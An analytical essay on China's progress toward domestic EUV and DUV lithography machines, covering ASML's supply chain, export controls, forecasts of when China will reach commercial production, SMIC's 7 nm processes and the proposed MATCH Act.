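An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. It has more than 100,000 components from about 5,100 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of it in-house. Several parts and materials come from just one or two companies. For instance, VerWey lists only two makers of the blank plates for EUV masks, both Japanese.

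ASML has tied its most important suppliers to itself through ownership and contracts. Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company that made its light sources. ASML's contracts also forbid core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A Chinese toolmaker therefore could not buy Zeiss's EUV optics even if every government lifted its export controls.

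EUV lithography also took decades to mature. Researchers began work on its forerunner in 1981. When the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented his first images in 1986, his audience hardly believed him, and American reviewers rejected a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories because they thought chips "would never" need such small features. American national laboratories did much of the early work, and Intel invested $200 million in the technology in 1992. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared only in 2019. Nikon and Canon, which had been leading makers of lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market.

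Much of that time went into making the machines reliable enough to use profitably. A toolmaker needs a capable chipmaker to run thousands of wafers through a new machine and find out what goes wrong. The EUV manager at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, described ASML and TSMC as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung also bought shares in ASML to keep the work going. TrendForce reports that even a new model of immersion DUV machine, a much more mature product, typically needs at least a year of adjustment before it is stable enough for production.

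### From one blocked sale to limits on older machines

The United States began pressing the Netherlands over EUV machines in 2018, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked the sale of one to China. ASML says no customer there has ever received one.

The controls on DUV machines came later and were looser. The American rules of October 2022 covered many chipmaking tools, but the Netherlands did not require licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines until 2023. The United States separately restricted two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch government took over licensing them on 7 September 2024, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

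Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 DUV machines. Later rules limit which Chinese fabs may buy them, but some can still import the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 model that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced 7 nm chips on ASML machines. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC own enough ASML machines to keep expanding for several years.

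The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would go further by banning the sale of immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies and the servicing of machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. The bill had not become law when Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* described it in the summer of 2026. A servicing ban could quickly hurt Chinese chipmaking, because nearly all of China's advanced chips depend on these machines. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

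### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had secretly built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen. The investigation, also published by Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mainly on two people who knew the project. They said the machine had been complete since early 2025 and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. It fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

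Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. Many of these engineers were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they had valuable knowledge and fewer professional ties to hold them back. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000, and some recruits worked under false names. Lin Nan, one of the best known, had led ASML's work on light source technology. Unlike the guest lecturers on jet engines, these recruits could stay and correct mistakes.

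The builders got parts by dismantling older ASML machines and buying components second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries. The prototype also contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About a hundred recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed. The optics remain the main weakness. An institute in Changchun found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but its mirrors are still well short of Zeiss's.

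A different Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The company says that 90 percent of it is Chinese. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, forty times as much. If exposure speed rose in proportion to power, a machine with the Chinese source would take forty times as long to expose a wafer. The difference in total printing time would be somewhat smaller, since moving and aligning a wafer takes the same time in both machines.

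Besides producing enough power, the source has to run for months without coating the mirrors in tin. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, an electric discharge, so 15 watts is not the Chinese record. Lin Nan's team converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, and would need about 5.5 percent for a commercial machine.

Announcements like Langdao Silex's warrant some skepticism. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that local governments, universities and companies in China compete for state money, and that a breakthrough helps them get it. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks Beijing may also want to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He recalls a Chinese DUV machine that caused excitement some years ago but has yet to be used in mass production (Jo 2026,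 *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). There is less reason to doubt the Shenzhen machine on these grounds, because its builders tried to hide it.

Chinese chipmakers do not yet use EUV in production. Richard Yu, a senior executive at Huawei, which coordinates much of the lithography work, acknowledged in October 2026 that China still depends on DUV. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reports that the company hopes to compensate with "logic folding", a chip layout that shortens the wires between circuits and may make a chip faster without finer lines. But ASML's customers can also shorten their wires, while printing finer lines.

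### Five domestic DUV machines or twelve

China is much closer with immersion DUV. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making these machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carries a later Reuters report, identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in August 2023 with seven billion yuan of registered capital. It says Aishengna had taken over teams from two older developers. One was SMEE, the state's lithography company since 2002. The other was Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei.

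In September the Financial Times reported a higher number, with its sources expecting Yuliangsheng to produce twelve machines by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the two reports name different producers. Adding their figures to get seventeen would probably count the same machines twice, since Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng staff and the two companies share an address.

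The five machines were most likely a first batch, and the twelve a later, more ambitious goal for the whole year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered five machines, which would leave five months for another seven. The larger figure refers to machines produced and the smaller one partly to deliveries, so the larger may also include prototypes that never leave the developer. The trade site All About Industries, citing Chinese media, gives a third figure of six deliveries by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware attributes the low output to late component deliveries, which makes twelve look optimistic.

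All these numbers are small compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships in a typical year. Five would be 4 percent of that total and twelve would be 9 percent. The Chinese machines are also less capable. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008, so the lead by date of introduction is about 18 years. Nobody has published the new machine's speed or overlay. The first units are going to SMIC, CXMT and a third chipmaker, Hua Hong, for testing, and SMIC has started with relatively simple chips.

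The machines are only partly Chinese. According to the Financial Times, Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry think the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. Many other critical components come from Japan. ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the supply of DUV light sources. To replace these imports, Huawei has invested in a Chinese light source maker, RSLaser, and a lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics.

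Second-hand lenses are good enough for a dozen machines for engineers to learn from, but they cannot support an industry. A Chinese machine built around a lens from a working ASML machine adds nothing to the country's total capacity. The supply of old lenses is also limited, and future export controls could cover the Japanese parts. The number of machines with Chinese lenses and light sources would therefore measure independence better than the total number of machines.

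### A forecast from ASML's own history

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate when Chinese-made lithography machines will get past the prototype stage and into large-scale commercial use. It set one milestone for DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and another for EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

The first method compares whole industries. It takes the time the world needed to go from its first steps in a technology to commercial production, and adds it to the date of China's first steps. For DUV, one version counts 30 years from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first research machine, to 2018, when TSMC began commercial 7 nm production. Adding those 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The other version counts 27 years from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991 to the same 2018 endpoint. Adding those 27 years to 2011, when SMEE produced its first machine of that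 type, gives 2038.

The timeline for EUV runs from 1997, when an American industry consortium formed, to 2020, when TSMC first produced 5 nm chips. China's timeline could start in 2015, when the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" set EUV as a goal, or in 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work.

The second method matches China's best machine in 2025 to the old ASML machine it most resembled, then measures how long ASML took to advance from there. The forecasters matched Yuliangsheng's DUV prototype to ASML's 2007 technology. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC was using such machines commercially in 2018. The forecasters matched the Shenzhen EUV prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

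| Milestone and method | World's or ASML's interval | Added to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry, early | 1988–2018 (30 years) | 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry, late | 1991–2018 (27 years) | 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product, early | 2007–2015 (8 years) | 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV, product, late | 2007–2018 (11 years) | 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry, early | 1997–2020 (23 years) | 2015 | 2038 |
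| 5 nm EUV, industry, late | 1997–2020 (23 years) | 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product, early | 2008–2020 (12 years) | 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV, product, late | 2006–2020 (14 years) | 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoints for DUV are about 2035 under both methods. For EUV, they are about 2041 under the first method and 2038 under the second. The group presents these dates as base rates, which are starting points to adjust using other evidence.

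The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both take their intervals largely from the same company and assume that China moves at the same speed. In DUV, China's pace has in fact been close to the original one. If SMEE in 2002 was where the world was in 1988, and Yuliangsheng in 2025 was where ASML was in 2007, China took 23 years to cover 19 years of progress. From SMEE's 2011 machine to 2025, it covered 16 years of progress in 14 years.

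For EUV, the estimate of China's pace depends heavily on the start date. If China began in 2015, it took ten years to make the progress that took the pioneers nine to eleven, again about the same pace. If it began in 2021, it made that progress in four years, more than twice as fast as the pioneers, and at that speed it would reach commercial production between 2029 and 2031. The 2021 start date therefore supports both the earliest forecast and the latest one in the table, 2044, which assumes the pioneers' pace. Neither forecast is very plausible. The 2044 schedule puts China in 2025 where the pioneers were in 2001, and the prototype suggests it was further along. The earliest forecast requires China to keep up its early pace, which it probably won't, because assembling a prototype partly from salvaged ASML components doesn't test the skills needed to make thousands of reliable parts.

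The match with 2006–2008 is uncertain because ASML was shipping its demonstration machines to others by then, while the Shenzhen prototype had not printed a chip. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to ASML's first prototype of 2001, the product method gives 2044 as well.

### Reasons to expect a faster or slower pace

ASML is the only company that has succeeded with EUV, so a forecast based on it alone doesn't account for the chance of failure. Nikon and Canon also tried, and they had money, experience and excellent optics. Including them would move the expected date later or add a substantial probability that China never succeeds. On the other hand, all three companies were trying something that might have been impossible, while China knows that EUV works.

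A follower can skip dead ends. ASML tried to make EUV light from xenon before it settled on tin, and the basic design is now public. Knowing what worked saves the most time in the research stage and much less in the last stage, when engineers improve yield and reliability. That last stage took up most of the years between ASML's demonstration machines and commercial production.

Experienced people probably help more than documents. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's CSET, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled staff as the most important thing China lacked for making chip equipment, with about as much weight as investment, blueprints and sample machines combined. The sample is small, but Reuters' account of the Shenzhen project is consistent with their view. Hiring also has limits, because a retired ASML engineer knows one part of the machine, and much of the critical knowledge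 belongs to Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf and thousands of smaller firms.

China has hacked ASML several times, and a former employee took secrets to China. ASML said the employee's theft was probably not material to its business. Stolen files should be more useful to China in lithography than they were in jet engines, because former ASML staff can explain them. But the files alone do not give China the ability to polish the machines' mirrors.

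AI could speed up China's work on lithography machines in ways that were unavailable to ASML when it developed its own. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write it. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The AI Futures Project leaves the size of this effect open. It could be the largest effect of all, since the project's forecasts reach into the 2030s, but engineers would still have to grow crystals, coat mirrors and run wafers for months. ASML can also use AI, which would move the frontier further away without delaying China's arrival at a fixed milestone.

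The Chinese state can pay for work that no company would finance. Its main chip fund has about $48 billion for its third phase and names lithography as a target. China might want more than a hundred EUV machines a year for AI chips, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens. The state also funds alternatives, such as a Tsinghua University design, still an academic project, that would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator.

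Weak suppliers are the main reason to expect China to progress more slowly. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before EUV development began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market even for the photoresists that DUV machines use. Progress in lenses and light sources would not make China independent if it still had to import photoresist from Japan. Controls on etching and measuring equipment could also make it harder to test an EUV machine on realistic chips.

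In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run a Chinese lithography machine in its fab. Fabs that could buy from ASML had good reason to do so, and without customers, Chinese toolmakers could not learn from production. The controls have weakened this obstacle. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, argues that they force fabs to work with domestic suppliers. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), Huawei now brings fabs and toolmakers together, which nobody did before.

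One can see how much these factors matter by changing the pace in the product method:

| China's pace compared with ASML's | 7 nm DUV | 5 nm EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters as fast | 2036–2040 | 2041–2044 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times as fast | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice as fast | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

China seems most likely to develop both machines somewhat faster than ASML did, because the design is already known and China has former ASML staff and money. At that pace, DUV machines would arrive in the early 2030s and EUV machines in the mid-2030s or a little later. To have commercial EUV machines before 2030, China would need to do in under five years what took ASML at least twelve.

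### Other forecasts and the July news

Published forecasts seem to disagree widely, but many of them describe different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China 10–15 years behind | 2034–2039, if it moves at ASML's pace |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | about 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV; "pre-commercial" EUV | by 2030 |
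| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of 7 nm DUV; of 5 nm EUV | 2032–2038; 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Volume production of immersion DUV; an EUV machine | 2028–2031; not before about 2036 |
| Head of Zeiss's chip business, September 2026 | A Chinese EUV machine | about 2041 |

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, looks far more optimistic about China than the rest, but "pre-commercial" is a broad term. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about a pre-commercial Chinese EUV machine by 2030 even if commercial production is still many years away. The two views do conflict on DUV, where a fully domestic machine by 2030 would need Chinese-made lenses and light sources within four years.

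The AI Futures Project found similar wording problems in forecasts by the RAND Forecasting Initiative and on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. For example, a single prototype might satisfy a Metaculus question about when China will have a "fully functional" EUV machine. The group also objects that these forecasts lack detailed reasoning.

The Swiss bank UBS used patents for light sources and lasers to estimate that China was where ASML had been around 2004, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Patents show what engineers are working on but are weak evidence of whether the result is reliable. The Zeiss manager acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to judge China's real progress, according to *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ahn also thinks volume production of EUV machines is unlikely within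 a decade, although he said in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration was possible. These opinions are not fully independent, because UBS and the AI Futures Project both reason from ASML's history, and Zeiss was part of it.

The June forecast concerned large-scale use of machines capable of 7 nm, and it already accounted for Yuliangsheng's goal of mass-producing a simpler machine in 2027. Some news coverage nevertheless treated the July production report as a refutation. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when the first machines were about to ship. In July, JPMorgan analysts also distinguished between a handful of machines and tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

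The news justifies a small change to the forecast. The AI Futures Project dates the NXT:1950i to 2009. ASML built a machine capable of 7 nm six years later, and TSMC first used one commercially nine years later. If the machines of 2026 equal the NXT:1950i, the product method now gives 2032–2035, a year earlier than before. The Financial Times dates the same machine to 2008, which would leave the forecast at 2033–2036.

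SMIC and others are willing to test the machines, which matters more than the number built because the lack of customers had been one of the main reasons to expect slow progress. A larger revision of that expectation would be reasonable if these fabs begin to sell chips made on Chinese machines, or if Aishengna delivers close to 20 in 2027.

### How much time the controls added

The control will probably delay China's use of EUV by much longer than controls did in any of the earlier cases. Without it, Chinese fabs would have bought the machines. A chipmaker that received one in 2019 and needed five years to bring it into volume production would have done so in 2024. If China gets its own commercial EUV machines between 2037 and 2039, the control will have added 13 to 15 years. Even if China develops them at twice ASML's pace, the control will have added seven or eight years.

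This estimate assumes that the Dutch government keeps the ban in place and that nobody smuggles a complete machine. Size alone would not prevent smuggling, since Toshiba Machine got 220-tonne milling machines to Leningrad. But Toshiba Machine took part in the deception, and an EUV machine would not run for long without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

The DUV controls have added much less time, because China stocked up before they took effect and can still buy some models. So far they have mainly limited how many advanced chips China can make. This limit will loosen once domestic machines become good enough for production, which UBS expects by 2031 at the latest.

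The controls may have sped up China's efforts to build its own lithography machines. China had wanted its own lithography industry since at least 2002, but SMEE achieved little while Chinese fabs could buy from ASML. The recruitment drive began in 2019, the year of the blocked sale, and Huawei turned to chipmaking equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020. Without the controls, Chinese fabs would have made chips with EUV years ago, but a Chinese EUV machine would probably be further away than it is now.

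## Chip factories and the tools that China has learned to make

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. Lithography machines are one kind, and Chinese companies now sell many of the others to Chinese fabs. The same government supported all these toolmakers over the same years, yet they have caught up much faster with some machines than with others. Comparing the machines therefore helps to show which features of a technology make a lead last.

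### Etching, coating, cleaning and measuring

After a lithography machine prints a pattern in the photoresist, an etching tool carves that pattern into the material underneath. A cleaning tool strips off the leftover resist. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, a polishing tool flattens the surface, and the cycle starts again. Metrology tools measure the width of the lines, the thickness of the films and the alignment of the layers, so engineers can correct errors before those errors ruin more wafers.

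Chinese tools made up 35 percent of what Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. Tom's Hardware takes these figures from China's semiconductor industry association. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, has published a different set of figures, on sales worldwide:

| Type of tool | Chinese share of Chinese fabs' purchases, 2025 | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 |
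|---|---|---|
| Etching | above 40% | under 3% to almost 9% (with cleaning) |
| Deposition | above 40% | 2% to 7% |
| Metrology | 25% | not among the types with gains |
| Lithography | 18% | almost no gain |

The association counts purchases by fabs in China, while CSET counts toolmakers' revenue wherever their customers are. A Chinese company that sells only at home can therefore have a large share by the first measure and a much smaller share by the second. If Chinese fabs buy a third of the world's etching tools and get 40 percent of them from Chinese firms, those firms have about 13 percent of world sales. That is close to the 11 percent CSET found for dry etching, the kind that matters most for advanced chips.

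The same calculation casts doubt on the figure for lithography. China accounted for a third of ASML's system sales in 2025. If it bought a third of all lithography machines and 18 percent of those were Chinese, Chinese firms would have 6 percent of the world market. But in CSET's data for 2024, Dutch and Japanese firms together had 96 percent, which left 4 percent for everyone else. The association may have counted machines instead of money, or included tools for packaging (enclosing and connecting finished chips), which CSET counts separately. China is thus weaker in the lithography that matters for advanced chips than the 18 percent figure implies.

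Neither source measures how good the tools are. Many Chinese fabs make older generations of chips, so a 40 percent share of etching purchases does not mean that Chinese tools do 40 percent of the etching on a 7 nm production line. CSET warns that market share lags innovation and is weak evidence of what a particular company can make.

### Why polishing came before lithography

The precision that each tool requires explains a good part of the order in which China has learned to make them. The best evidence comes from deposition, where largely the same Chinese companies sell several kinds of tool to the same customers. By 2024 they had 10 percent of world sales in physical vapour deposition and 7 percent in chemical vapour deposition. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, they had less than 1 percent, and their share had not grown in five years.

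But precision cannot be the whole explanation, because China has only 4 percent of the market for i-line lithography machines, which print the coarse patterns of old chips. Lithography machines are hard to make even for simple chips, because they need excellent lenses and stages that move a wafer quickly and stop in exactly the right place. Toolmakers buy many of their parts from specialists, and an older CSET study lists access to such parts among the five things that would most help China catch up. Finding someone who can make a lithography lens is harder than buying the motors, pumps and valves for a polishing machine, because many industries use those parts.

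The number of established suppliers is an unreliable guide to how hard a market is to enter. Lithography has one dominant seller, ASML, and is hard to enter, but Chinese firms have gained ground in other markets that American firms dominate. In physical vapour deposition, where American firms have 86 percent of the market, the Chinese company Naura went from 1 percent to 10 percent in five years. In polishing tools, where American firms have 60 percent, China made its largest gain in any major type of fab equipment. Dominance protects a seller much more when it reflects knowledge that is hard to acquire, as with ASML, than when it reflects customers' habits.

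Working closely with customers helps other toolmakers, as it helped ASML. China's share of world sales of polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the American controls of October 2022. Almost all of that gain came from Hwatsing, which supplies SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT and works with them on improvements. A fab can try an unfamiliar polishing machine at one step and go back to the old one if the new one performs poorly. Trying a new lithography machine is riskier, because the layers it prints have to line up with layers from the fab's other machines.

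Earlier experience helped some companies, such as Hwatsing, which grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000. China also bought experience abroad. In 2016 the state-backed investor Beijing E-Town acquired Mattson Technology, an American company that now leads the small market for dry stripping tools, which remove photoresist. CSET counts Mattson's sales as Chinese, so some of China's 35 percent share of that market comes from an acquisition rather than from tools Chinese engineers learned to build. An early start was not enough for the lithography company SMEE, which dates from 2002, eleven years before Hwatsing became a company, but has made far less progress.

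Metrology tools are hard for any newcomer to make because they have to be more precise than the processes they measure. A fab that relies on a faulty one will wrongly adjust its other machines. This probably explains why Chinese fabs still buy three-quarters of their metrology tools abroad, even though these tools are much simpler than lithography scanners.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on immersion DUV machines that it bought from ASML before the controls or under their exceptions. It uses multipatterning to make up for the lack of EUV, and its method for the finest features relies heavily on deposition and etching. The fab prints a row of widely spaced lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrower lines of film in place of each. Doing this twice turns each printed line into four, so a pattern that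 repeats every 128 nanometres becomes one that repeats every 32. The new lines are automatically aligned with one another. China's progress in etching and deposition therefore partly offsets its weakness in lithography.

N+3 is the third of SMIC's 7 nm processes. Ahmad, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, and compared it under electron microscopes with a chip made with TSMC's N6 process. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. Its fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, were taller and narrower than TSMC's, which is what chipmakers want. Some of N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest processors, but the researchers call that comparison cherry-picked, since a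 process depends on all its layers.

SMIC's lag has been fairly steady so far:

| SMIC process | SMIC's first chips | Comparable TSMC process | TSMC's first volume production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2019 | 16 nm | 2015 | 4 |
| N+1 | by 2022 | 7 nm (N7) | 2018 | at most 4 |
| N+2 | 2023 | 7 nm (N7) | 2018 | 5 |
| N+3 | 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 |
| 5 nm class | perhaps 2028 | 5 nm (N5) | 2020 | about 8 |

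The last row is an estimate. TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and colleagues sketch a possible N+4 that would match the density of TSMC's N5 without EUV. They expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, which took two years, so N+4 would probably arrive no earlier than 2028. TSMC has meanwhile moved on to 2 nm, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes a rapid expansion of that capacity.

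The table suggests that the controls added very little time at 7 nm. SMIC was four years behind TSMC at 14 nm, when it could still buy nearly everything except EUV machines, and four or five years behind at 7 nm. The effect is much larger at 5 nm. With EUV machines, a Chinese chipmaker could plausibly have reached 5 nm in 2024, again about four years after TSMC. If SMIC reaches 5 nm in 2028 without them, the control will have added about four years.

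Transistor density alone makes SMIC's chips look better than they are, because a phone's speed and battery life also depend on how much power the transistors need. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20 percent faster and draws 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much work for the same energy. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better designs, and the rest comes from newer TSMC processes that SMIC cannot match.

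### Yield, cost and volume

SMIC does not publish yields for its 7 nm processes, so outsiders must infer them from the chips. SMIC's N+3 process needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. Tom's Hardware explains that the extra patterning is risky because yield in the wiring layers can collapse suddenly once small alignment errors add up past a certain point. Transistors usually get worse more gradually. N+3 therefore almost certainly costs more per working chip than N6, but nobody outside SMIC can say how much more.

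SMIC is profitable despite its high costs. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, although that figure covers all its chips, most of which are much older types. Chinese designers who cannot use TSMC have few alternatives, so SMIC can pass some of its costs on to them.

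Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the Chinese government has responded by making SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to Hua Hong. SMIC's engineers can explain what the written instructions leave out, so Hua Hong should learn the processes much faster than SMIC did. Once it has, sanctions on SMIC alone will achieve less. But Hua Hong will still need its own lithography machines, which are in limited supply.

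### A stock of machines that wears out

China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent that year to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. Chinese chipmakers appear to have stockpiled equipment while they could, although a boom in fabs for older chips would produce a similar pattern. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, says that Huawei used networks of affiliated companies to get older immersion machines that the rules still allowed into China.

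Stockpiled chips keep fairly well, but a lithography machine deteriorates with daily use. Ultraviolet light slowly degrades its optics and the chamber of its laser, and its pumps and seals wear out. Engineers also have to recalibrate it often, and they need the manufacturer's software to diagnose faults. Since multipatterning depends on alignment within a few nanometres, a neglected machine would probably become useless for 7 nm chips long before it stopped working. The fab could still use it for less advanced chips, so a loss of servicing would affect the most advanced production first.

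A simple model shows how much servicing matters. If a fraction *d* of the machines drops out of advanced production each year, then after *t* years the share still in use is

(1 − d)ᵗ

Nobody has published the rate at which Chinese fabs lose machines, so the rates here are invented. With good servicing and a loss of 3 percent a year, 86 of every 100 machines remain after five years. If losses rise to 20 percent a year, only 33 remain. New machines can make up for the losses. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. A fleet of that size would lose 36 machines in the first year at the higher rate, while Aishengna hopes to build 20 in 2027.

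Moving to finer chips would also reduce the number of wafers SMIC's existing lithography machines can process each month. A future N+4 process would need quadruple patterning on more layers and therefore more masks, each of which takes machine time. Unlike a company that can buy new machines, SMIC has to choose between making more chips and making better ones.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines in Chinese fabs, including models they can no longer sell there. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that wants to stop this, argues that a servicing ban could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. Chinese fabs also use independent engineers and grey-market parts, and they combine pieces of old ASML machines, which keeps some machines running but reduces the total number.

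SMIC has introduced its N+2 and N+3 processes despite the 2022 restrictions on US persons' work for advanced Chinese fabs, which is some evidence that fabs can cope with losing foreign help. But American companies mainly make etching, deposition and metrology tools, and Chinese firms know the first two types quite well, which makes repairs easier. No Chinese company has comparable experience with ASML's machines, so FDD Action's prediction is more plausible for lithography than SMIC's record since 2022 would suggest. FDD Action supports the ban, however, and its timeline of "within a few years" is still a guess.

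### At least half from domestic suppliers

Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required companies that add fab capacity to buy at least half the equipment from Chinese toolmakers. This gives the toolmakers the customers they need to improve. It also forces some fabs to use Chinese tools where foreign ones would work better, which may lower yields for a while.

Tom's Hardware argues that the requirement guarantees buyers for China's new lithography machines, whatever their quality. That overstates it, because a fab can meet the requirement with other tools. Suppose a quarter of its budget goes on lithography, and it buys 18 percent of that at home. It then reaches half overall if 61 percent of its remaining spending is domestic:

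0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 61% ≈ 50%

That is well above the shares in the table for etching and deposition, so the requirement puts the most pressure on the types of tool where Chinese companies are already fairly strong. A fab can keep buying ASML machines as long as the law allows.

Such demand can make a company grow fast. Naura earned 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, against 6 billion in all of 2020. Yet Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* reports that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean used those words to describe China's tool industry. They were asking the state for a concentrated national effort, so they had a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses. But their complaint that public money was spread over too many competing projects is consistent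 with the slow progress in lithography, which needs many difficult parts to work together.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), in the version that four senators introduced in April, would ban sales of immersion machines and several specialised etching and deposition tools to all of China, except to existing fabs that foreign companies own. Five Chinese companies would also lose access to nearly all other foreign chipmaking equipment with any American content, and to servicing, which the bill defines broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

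A less noticed clause applies the same restrictions to every Chinese maker of chip tools. It could cut off the Japanese parts in China's new lithography machines, which would delay the replacements for ASML's machines. It could also hurt companies such as Naura if their etching and deposition tools contain foreign parts.

The bill includes a test of foreign availability, which the American encryption rules lacked. Apart from the tools it names, the bill covers a type of equipment only if China cannot make enough to meet 75 percent of its own demand, at a quality good enough for advanced chipmakers elsewhere. None of the four types in the table comes near 75 percent, so the test would exempt little today.

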